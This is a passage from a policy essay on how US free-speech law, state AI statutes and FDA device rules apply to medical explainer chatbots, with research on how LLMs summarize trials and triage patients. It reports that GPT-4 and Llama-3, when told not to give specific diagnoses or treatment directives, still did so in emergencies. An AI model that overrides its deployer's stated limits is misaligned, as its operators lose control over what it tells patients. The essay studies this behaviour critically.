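In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors. It treated creating and sharing information as speech, even though the information was commercial data. *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that made crisis pregnancy clinics tell clients about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection.

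The most recent of the three is the Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided 8–1 on 31 March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who used only conversation, challenged a state ban on therapy intended to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment and that any effect on speech was incidental. The Court disagreed, because her speech did not become conduct "just because the State may call it that". It held that the ban favoured one viewpoint and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny. Laws rarely survive that test, which requires them to be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

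Applied to an explainer tool, the argument runs as follows:

1. A statement about what a trial found is speech (*Sorrell*).
2. It remains fully protected when the subject is medicine and the speaker is a professional (*NIFLA*).
3. The government cannot reduce that protection by calling the statement a treatment (*Chiles*) or, by extension, a device function.
4. Device law would apply because of what the tool talks about. A program that explains fertiliser trials needs no clearance.
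5. The requirement therefore depends on content and must pass strict scrutiny. It is also especially suspect because the maker needs permission before it can speak.

In an article introduced on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Barbara Evans contends that the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support regulates the content of physicians' professional speech. The trade group NetChoice argues more broadly in *SCOTUS to Colorado* that, under *Chiles*, no government can escape the First Amendment by relabeling speech as conduct.

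The first premise is less secure for a chatbot than for a book. The *Garcia* judge left open whether a chatbot's output is speech, and the free speech group FIRE criticised her for it. By contrast, Thayer (2026) argues in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* that chatbots have much weaker protection because they are interactive services that respond to individual users. But even if a model has no rights, its maker can claim a right to publish and its users a right to receive information. Those claims seem strong when the output accurately describes a published trial.

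### The reply: function and claims

The FDA could reply that device law regulates what a product does and the purpose its maker sells it for. A glucose meter also communicates, since its only output is a number, but the FDA may require evidence that the number is right. A program that turns cholesterol and blood pressure into a risk estimate is similar. The agency may also rely on the maker's advertising, because the Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that courts may use speech as evidence of intent.

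*Chiles* does not rule out this reply. Colorado allowed counsellors to affirm a young client's identity but not to help change it. The FDA, by contrast, would require the same evidence for a tool whether it favoured or opposed statins. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a law regulating content without favouring a viewpoint would raise a "different and more difficult question". The majority noted that Chiles, the counsellor in the case, did not prescribe medication or use medical devices.

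The reply is weaker when the product only writes sentences. In *Chiles*, the Court recognised an exception for laws that restrict expression for reasons unrelated to its message, such as a ban on outdoor fires that also covers flag burning. The FDA is concerned that patients will believe a misleading explanation, and that concern is about the message.

The agency may not be able to rely on history either. Colorado said its law belonged to a long tradition of medical licensing, but the Court observed that the first state bill to license counsellors came only in 1976. Congress introduced premarket review for medical devices in the same year. The Court was more comfortable with malpractice suits, because they require proof that a breach of duty caused an injury (Supreme Court). On that reasoning, a patient's lawsuit over a wrong explanation would survive a First Amendment challenge more easily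 than a rule requiring explanations to be approved in advance.

A court might avoid the constitutional question, as the majority did in *Lowe*, by reading the definition of a device to exclude impersonal explanation. The FDA's policy on patient education already leaves most such explanation unregulated. There is also no obvious case in which a court would have to decide the question. When Becker wrote in May 2026, the FDA had taken no enforcement action against medical chatbots and had issued no specific guidance on them.

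### Which side covers which version

The free speech objection is strongest for version 1, the fixed summary of STAREE, which is as impersonal as Lowe's newsletter. It is nearly as strong for version 2, which answers questions about the trial. In *Rosemond v. Markham* (2015), a federal court in Kentucky ruled that the state could not use its psychology licensing law to stop a newspaper columnist from answering a parent's letter. Unlike the columnist's published reply, the tool's answers are private, but an answer about the trial would be much the same for any user.

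Version 3 filters studies by the woman's age, sex and diagnoses. The *Park* court thought catering to a certain category of subscriber could make advice personal, but Kry objected that almost every publisher does that. A magazine for people with diabetes also chooses studies that suit its readers. Kry's objection should succeed as long as the tool only selects studies and does not judge which treatment suits the woman.

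Each side has a good argument about part of version 4. The risk estimate resembles a meter reading, and the FDA could ask the maker to validate the calculation without approving any of the text. The surrounding account of the trial is harder to separate from ordinary speech. If the FDA objected only to its tone, for example as too enthusiastic about statins, the maker would have a strong case.

The FDA's reply is strongest for version 5, which tells the woman to start, stop or change a drug. White would have let the government license a person who gave such advice for a living. But his opinion carries less weight since *Chiles*, because the plaintiff in that case also spoke to individual clients and the Court still applied strict scrutiny. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson quoted White in her dissent. Personal advice is therefore easier to regulate than publication, but the First Amendment still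 covers it.

### State laws on medical chatbots

States have meanwhile passed narrower laws about AI. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. They must state in each message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person. A message that a licensed professional has read and reviewed is exempt. The law would cover a clinic that used version 4 to send patients unreviewed explanations of their results, but not a company that sold the same tool directly to the public.

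AB 489, in force since January 2026, covers the companies that develop and deploy AI systems. It prohibits words in a system's advertising or operation that imply its advice comes from a licensed human professional. Whether a statin tool breaks this law doesn't depend on how well it explains STAREE. It could break the law by calling itself "your online cardiologist", even if everything it said about the trial was correct, and could explain the trial badly without breaking the law if it made no such claim. Such a law is fairly safe from the free speech objection because it targets deception similar to fraud, which is one of the few kinds of speech that *Chiles* leaves open to regulation.

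Illinois went further in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts educational material that does not purport to offer therapy, so a tool that explains an antidepressant trial should be lawful, but it might not be if it also counsels the reader about her depression.

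By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). These bans are more open to challenge than the rules on titles, because *Chiles* treats talk therapy as speech. A state could answer that its ban favours no viewpoint and that a chatbot, unlike Chiles, has no licence.

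Delaware's HB 191, passed in 2026, may be the most important of these laws for explainer tools. It prohibits a "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse". According to Cooley, it also bars such entities from obtaining a licence or practising medicine in the state. The ban on practising medicine isn't limited to mental health and applies even if the tool makes no false claim. Versions 1 and 2 are probably lawful, version 5 is probably unlawful, and the legality of version 4 depends on how Delaware's courts define the practice of medicine.

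### The federal effort to override state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It did not itself override any state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

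The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments in July on a proposed statement that federal rules would override conflicting parts of state laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that neither a president nor an agency can override state law without authority from the Constitution or Congress. A policy statement also lacks the force of a regulation, so courts would follow it only if its reasoning persuaded them.

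Political and legal pressure can still change state laws. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based mainly on notices. EPIC says the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a revision that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Congress had not passed either version by early December, and Democrats take control of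 the House in January.

Even the stricter version would probably leave most medical chatbot laws in place. It preserves laws that apply to everyone, which should include medical practice acts. It also preserves rules for those who deploy AI, such as the clinics covered by AB 3030. Bans on AI therapy and on false medical titles fall outside its three areas.

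## What studies show about explanations given to patients

American and European device laws mostly don't regulate general explanations and are strictest about instructions to patients. That makes sense if risk rises steadily from version 1 of the statin tool, which gives a fixed summary, to version 5, which gives an instruction. Recent studies give some support to this order, but they also found that models often overstate research when summarising it. These studies have hardly examined version 4, which applies a trial to the patient's own results.

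### Summaries that claim more than the research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full articles on clinical studies. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the limits on whom it covers, moving it from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. For example, "atorvastatin reduced cardiovascular events among these Australians aged 70 or over" might become "statins prevent heart attacks in older people".

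Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. When the researchers asked only for a summary, ChatGPT-4o gave broad conclusions for 65 of them and LLaMA 3.3 70B for 89. Six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to give a broad conclusion. The three Claude models were not, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave broad conclusions for 40 abstracts, which was close to the threshold for significance.

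Instructing models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, except in Claude. Temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's wording varies at random, also affected the odds, which were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. The maker of an explainer tool can choose the temperature, but someone using an ordinary chatbot usually can't.

The 100 full articles also had summaries in NEJM Journal Watch, which experts write for doctors. These summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the only models in this comparison, had nearly five times the odds of containing one as the expert summaries. The expert summaries are a demanding standard, and a university press office might exaggerate as much as the models did.

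The study measured wording, not whether the evidence justified a broader claim, so some of the changes it counted may be harmless. It also did not test whether readers drew different conclusions. The models rarely turned description into advice, so a summary can exaggerate a drug's benefit without telling anyone to take it. With the simple request, GPT-4 Turbo turned a descriptive conclusion into a recommendation for 5 of the 200 abstracts and did the opposite for 7.

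Companies have since replaced these models, so their individual rates are out of date. But several of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones, so a maker can't assume that upgrading to a newer model will make its summaries more faithful.

*ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) reports a small blinded trial that compared 18 summaries by ChatGPT-4o with 18 by people. The summaries were of reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. *ReLay* (2026), a paper on personalised summaries, places the trial among results in which models did as well as people or better on measures such as readability, informativeness and adherence to guidelines. A summary can score well on those measures and still draw a broader conclusion than the evidence supports.

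*ReLay* also cites evidence that medical writers spend an average of more than 165 minutes on a plain-language summary, and that models can cut drafting time by over 40%. That is a good argument for version 1, because an editor can use some of the saved time to compare the draft with the paper. Version 2, which answers free-form questions about the trial, has no editor to catch an exaggeration before the patient reads it.

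### Evidence that patients understand more

The clearest evidence of benefit comes from radiology. In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, a 2026 randomised trial, people understood an AI-simplified report significantly better than the radiologist's original. The researchers generated the simplified version with a request any patient could type, "Can you explain this radiology report in simple terms?" The trial tested only one brain MRI report, so the result may not apply to other reports.

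A much larger body of work relies on weaker measures. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a systematic review, found 38 studies with 12,922 simplified reports. Its main outcomes were ratings by 387 laypeople and 121 clinicians, and formulas that estimate how hard a text is to read. Almost all the studies used OpenAI's models. The review excluded studies that dealt only with chatbot conversations, so its findings apply more to single rewritten reports than to patients' follow-up questions.

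Patients' ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation is right. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in a patient's style. The physicians saw clear differences in quality between the models, but the laypeople rated all three favourably. Among ChatGPT's answers, the ones physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The group was very small and the laypeople averaged about 25 years old, but the result gives some support to the FDA's stricter treatment of software for patients.

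Understanding a text better also helps patients less if the text leaves out or distorts something important. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* warns that simplified reports may omit clinically relevant details or convey a radiologist's uncertainty poorly. A patient could fully understand "the scan shows no tumour" and still be misled, if the radiologist had written only that a tumour was unlikely.

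These radiology tools explain one person's findings, so they are closer to version 4 than to a summary of a trial. The best evidence of benefit is therefore for software that is hard to classify under both American and European law.

### Good models, poor results with users

The usefulness of an answer also depends on what users tell the model and how they understand its reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Participants imagined themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios based on conditions such as gallstones and pneumonia. They named the conditions they considered relevant and chose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

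The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, often the National Health Service's.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

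Information was lost at several points in the conversations. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers sampled, the user's first message left out necessary details, though seven of those users supplied more later. Across the whole trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but only 34% of the conditions they suggested were correct. Users barely improved on this when picking out conditions, as 38.7% of those in their final answers were correct.

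Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care.

The trial also casts doubt on ways of testing a product without real users. A model's scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people would do with it. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores for each scenario did not track those of the real participants. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) similarly argues that tests usually start from a case that someone has already put in order, and so skip the stage at which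 a patient tries to describe what is wrong.

This problem is probably smaller for a dedicated version 4 than for a general-purpose chatbot. The tool can have fixed fields for cholesterol, blood pressure and medication, so the woman doesn't have to know which facts matter, though she could still misunderstand the result.

The participants were not ill, and the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the age of the model, according to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The objection is fair for the exact figures, but a more capable model would not necessarily fix the problem, because the models in the trial already answered mostly correctly when given the full case. The triage studies described below used newer models but no human users, so they can't show whether people now do better.

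### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

In February 2026, about seven weeks after ChatGPT Health launched, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published what they described as the first independent evaluation of the product, Healthcare Brew (2026) reported.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in two versions each. One version contained only symptoms and history, while the other added findings such as laboratory values and vital signs. They also varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which produced 960 responses. In each response, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours or going to the emergency department.

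ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of 64 emergency responses (51.6%), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. This widely reported figure comes from only four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. It was also too cautious at times, recommending a doctor's visit in 64.8% of cases that patients could have monitored at home.

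When the researchers added test results, ChatGPT Health's overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%, which is the most useful finding for a tool that reads a user's records. For example, it always told a man with a sore throat to stay at home if he reported a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, but usually sent him to a doctor if he gave only his symptoms. Test results did not improve its performance in emergencies, where the under-triage rate was 56.2% with them and 46.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

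Irrelevant data could also do harm. One vignette described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses when he gave only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood results, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide. More personal data can therefore improve an answer or cause the model to omit something important, and a maker would have to test for both.

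OpenAI's spokesperson told Michigan Public that the study did not represent the way people actually use ChatGPT. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined a similar objection. They gave the 60 vignettes to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the wording of the case and the form of the answer. Under-triage in the four emergency vignettes changed a great deal:

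| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergency under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four options | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four options | 21% |

All the under-triaged answers to the rewritten cases recommended care the same day, which the language models acting as judges scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many were also conditional. In the ketoacidosis case without laboratory results, the models told the patient to check his glucose and ketones and go to the emergency department if they were high or he couldn't check, but the test ended before he could reply. A physician who audited some of the answers also disagreed with the Mount Sinai team's view that the patient in the asthma case had to go to the emergency department at once.

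OpenAI is therefore right that the 51.6% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues found more under-triage with the more natural format. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so its real error rate remains unknown. They call for a test in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers, which they say their own study lacks.

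Newer models still underestimate how urgently some patients need care. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison from November 2026, scored 150 responses per model to patients' questions about breathing and lung problems. Under-triage occurred in 4.7% of ChatGPT-5.5's responses, 9.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 13.3% of Grok 4.1's. Among the 50 high-risk responses for each model, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%, so the errors were again more common where they can do the most harm. The cases differ from Mount Sinai's, so the lower overall rates don't prove that models have improved.

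### Models told not to act as devices

A maker might try to keep a general model within legal limits by telling it what they are. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tried this with GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation, that it could only support a health professional's judgment, and that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break the rules. They then asked each model about preventive care and about an emergency in each of five specialties, and repeated every request five times.

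In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama-3's included specific diagnosis or treatment advice, which the instructions prohibited. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance did not change the overall rates. The researchers judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but that is hard to reconcile with their own list of examples, which includes Llama-3 responses recommending aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose.

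Neither model gave device-like advice in its final answers about preventive care. Llama-3 began to in four responses, but quickly replaced the text with a refusal. Preventive care resembles a question about statins more than cardiac arrest does, so the study gives only limited support to the idea that an explainer tool would start giving instructions. It is hard to fault a model for telling someone to call an ambulance during a cardiac arrest, even if the rules prohibit it.

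The study tested two models that are now old, using instructions written for a doctor's office and the FDA's 2022 guidance. A written instruction did not reliably control them. A maker that relies on one today would need to test it on its own tool, with patients' questions and long conversations. Instructions can still be useful. In a single run by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, asking models to consider separately how serious a condition was and how soon it needed attention produced the highest triage accuracy in their paper, 90% for GPT-5.3 Instant.

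### Fewer disclaimers

Language models have largely stopped adding unprompted medical disclaimers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) submitted 500 questions based on patients' online searches, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

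The starting figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers on mental health, but to only 9.6% of those on test results and 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions. Disclaimers were therefore already rare on the subjects that explainer tools mostly deal with, so any later decline there removed little protection.

The researchers counted only explicit statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". They did not count advice to see a doctor, so the decline doesn't mean that models stopped referring people to professionals. They accessed the models through the companies' programming interfaces, and noted that consumer apps might behave differently.

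Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question. Their study did not test whether disclaimers change what patients do. A disclaimer may help a maker show the model's intended use, but a patient with ketoacidosis probably benefits more from learning which reading means she should go to hospital than from a reminder that the model is not a doctor.

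### The missing evidence on personal explanations

The studies support treating general explanations differently from instructions. An exaggerated summary can mislead many readers, but anyone can compare it with the published paper, and the maker can correct it. A user may leave out facts that a triage instruction depends on, and may act on the instruction within minutes. The higher error rates in high-risk cases are a good reason to test instructions before sale, even if the exact rates depend on the test format.

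There is much less evidence for version 4. The radiology trial measured how well people understood a report, and the Mount Sinai study measured how laboratory values affected triage. Neither tested whether a personal estimate of a drug's benefit is accurate or helps someone decide. They also don't show whether a woman would understand "about four percentage points over six years" better than "30% fewer events", or whether she would mistake a rough estimate for a precise one.

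There is also little evidence on what patients do after reading an explanation. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, found that research on chatbots for checking symptoms mostly measured what people said they intended to do, rather than whether they followed the advice or sought care. For a statin, the important outcomes would be whether the woman was still taking it a year later and whether that was the right choice for her.

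## General-purpose chatbots that answer health questions without device review

The FDA has not reviewed ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude as medical devices, though people use all three to interpret their test results and decide what to do about them. The dispute over whether the FDA should review these chatbots centres on ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI says is not for diagnosis or treatment.

### The case that ChatGPT Health is already a device

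In May 2026 Quincy Martin, a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, and Alex Peile, a Harvard law student, argued that the FDA could regulate ChatGPT Health under existing law. Their argument, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, has five steps:

1. Software is a device if its maker intends at least one of its functions for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.
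2. The FDA can infer that intention from the product's design, the way the company distributes it and the company's knowledge of how customers use it, as well as from advertising.
3. ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to users' own records, and OpenAI acknowledges that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health. Some will use the product to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor about a cough or a blemish.
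4. OpenAI has no guardrails that stop people from using the product for diagnosis, and leaving them out is a design choice.
5. The intended use therefore includes diagnosis from symptoms, despite the disclaimer, and the FDA should be obliged to act.

Martin and Peile give too much weight to how customers use a product, although the FDA does read intended use broadly and courts have often looked beyond a product's label. A company's knowledge that people use a general program for medical purposes is weak evidence of intended use unless the company's own conduct supports it. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry* did not expect the FDA ever to regulate ChatGPT itself, because medicine is not its intended use. He could imagine the agency regulating a similar product that a company sold to clinicians for diagnosis or treatment. His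 reasoning applies better to ChatGPT as a whole than to a part of it that OpenAI offers for health questions.

The libertarian magazine Reason takes a much narrower view of intended use. Its article *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, written before ChatGPT Health existed, defends mental health chatbots that offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises. It contrasts them with Rejoyn and DaylightRx, two apps that the FDA regulates because their makers market them as treatments. The FDA, however, has refused to limit the evidence of intended use to makers' claims. If only those claims counted, OpenAI's disclaimer would almost be enough to show that ChatGPT Health is not a medical device. Reason also argues that mental health chatbots do not evaluate their users or tailor medical interventions to them, which would be harder to argue for a product that reads a user's laboratory results.

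The main counterargument to the claim that the design invites medical questions is OpenAI's description of the product. In January, the company said it helps people with "everyday questions" and with patterns over time, "not just moments of illness". Its examples included preparing for an appointment, planning meals and workouts, and comparing insurance options. The FDA treats several of these uses as patient education or general wellness. However, "not just" implies that moments of illness are also among the uses.

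Other features make a better case for regulation than the cough and the blemish. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, a user can select a laboratory result and learn what it means without typing a question. ChatGPT may also send an update when new medical records arrive or when it detects a new trend in Apple Health data. The FDA doesn't have to infer these uses from customers' behaviour, because OpenAI built and described them. Interpreting a laboratory result goes beyond displaying it, and some of the updates resemble the glucose alerts the FDA already regulates. An update about cycling distance, however, would still be a wellness function.

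OpenAI says it worked with more than 260 physicians, who commented on its models' answers over 600,000 times, and that it scores the models against standards written by physicians. In July it added that physicians had tested the product with connected health data before release. These are the company's own accounts, and Mount Sinai researchers found that ChatGPT Health missed emergencies in their test. Still, the accounts contradict the suggestion that OpenAI has made no real effort to protect users.

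Martin and Peile want a stricter guardrail that prevents people from seeking medical advice at all. ChatGPT Health has no such restriction, but that is weak evidence of what OpenAI intends. A company that sells kitchen scales doesn't intend them for weighing drugs merely because it does nothing to prevent that use. The safeguards OpenAI does have may be better evidence of a medical purpose. A model trained to recognise when someone needs urgent care is doing a form of triage, so improving this safeguard makes the product look more like a medical device.

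The disclaimer therefore does not keep ChatGPT Health outside device law, and the product probably has at least one device function, interpreting laboratory results. The FDA looks at functions separately, so that function would not make the rest of ChatGPT a device. The FDA would also have no obligation to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners sued to make the FDA act against the use of drugs for lethal injection. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

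### What the FDA has said about chatbots

On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, said on television of products "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google" that "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Fox Business, *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*). The agency had just relaxed its guidance on wellness products and decision support. Makary said it would not try to shut a product down over one inaccurate result, but would guard against "major safety concerns".

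Makary was more lenient than the FDA's documents, since that day's decision support guidance still classes software that supports recommendations to patients as a device. His phrase also covers very different things, since a chatbot provides information both when it describes the STAREE trial and when it tells a woman that her cholesterol is too high for someone with her blood pressure. Speaking about wearables in the same interview, he said he did not want people changing their medicines because of a mere estimate. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quotes him as saying that "we can fight bad ideas with more ideas".

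A television interview doesn't bind the FDA, and Makary no longer runs the agency. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* names Kyle Diamantas as acting commissioner. In August the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments, but that the agency had not yet issued a policy. In practice, the FDA leaves general-purpose chatbots alone.

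### UpDoc and the FDA's count of zero

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that was "generative AI-enabled". Three months earlier, UpDoc (2026), a start-up that makes a diabetes app, announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical device software to use "patient-facing large language models". Both statements can be true, depending on what counts as a generative AI device.

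UpDoc is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A doctor enters a treatment plan that specifies the type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, target blood glucose and rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, or connects a glucose meter. The software applies the doctor's rules and gives the patient the next instruction.

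According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model conducts the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The same readings and rules therefore always produce the same dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* supports this account of the dosing, since it requires any future change to preserve "deterministic insulin dosing logic". The summary mentions a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" but never refers to AI or a language model.

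The health department may therefore count a device as generative only if the generative model produces its medical output. The department may also have relied on records like this summary, which don't reveal a language model. The definition matters for a chest X-ray program that the FDA recently cleared. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that the program's maker derived it from a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to particular tasks. But the program finds and locates abnormalities, so it needn't count as generative either.

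UpDoc might also have been announcing a different product. On the day of the announcement, the consultancy Innolitics could not tell whether it concerned the app cleared on 23 December 2025 or a newer version (*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026). *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, links it to the December clearance. The health department's statement in September also makes it unlikely that the FDA had since cleared a version in which the language model chose the dose.

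UpDoc's clearance involved no clinical study. The company showed that the app was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin program, and submitted software tests and usability studies with patients and clinicians. A fixed formula calculates the dose, but the result will be wrong if the model records a patient's reading of 180 as 118. Innolitics therefore considers the extraction of facts from the conversation the main point at which the model could cause harm.

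### Why the health mode is missing from Europe

OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from the January launch of ChatGPT Health. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (Axios, 2026) attributed this to local regulations requiring additional compliance measures. *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation that the product would not reach the UK and EU until the company had worked through such measures. Euronews (2026) pointed to Europe's stronger rules on health and data.

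None of these accounts names a particular law, but two EU laws are obvious candidates. A function that applies medical evidence to a user's own results probably needs a notified body's certificate under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). EU data protection law treats health data as a special category, which a company may process only on limited grounds such as explicit consent. Britain has its own device rules and a similar data protection law.

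Availability has since narrowed. In January, people in any country where OpenAI operated, except the excluded parts of Europe, could join the waiting list, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*. The version launched in July is only for users in the United States. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT now reads health data, just not in Germany* reported that it remained blocked in the EU, Switzerland and the UK, and in November OpenAI's help page still listed only US users. European law can't explain why Canadians could apply in January but could not use the July version. A more likely reason is that the medical records come from US providers.

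Europeans can still ask the ordinary version of ChatGPT about their health and paste in their results, but they don't get the connection to their records or the privacy protections that come with it.

### Four gaps in oversight

A company can release a general-purpose chatbot without anyone reviewing its health answers. The maker of a reviewed device has to define its use, test it for that use and show the FDA the results. OpenAI chose its own tests for ChatGPT Health, including HealthBench, a set of graded health conversations it had created. The first independent evaluation appeared only after people had begun using the product.

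A company whose product is not a device also has no duty under device law to report injuries. Senators Bill Cassidy and Josh Hawley asked OpenAI in a letter whether it had procedures to identify and track adverse events (Cassidy and Hawley). The public learned of Scott Winters's blood clots because he sued. A regulator that received reports from every maker could notice the same error in many places, which a single lawsuit would not show. Even with a duty to report, a company would miss many injuries because it sees the conversation but not what happens to the user afterwards.

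Device law does not require the company behind an unreviewed chatbot to tell anyone when a new model changes the answers. UpDoc, by contrast, agreed with the FDA on six categories of permitted change. It must test each change, and it tells patients and doctors through summaries in the app and the doctors' web portal. The FDA has also sent a warning letter to a company over unauthorised software changes to a patient monitoring device, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026).

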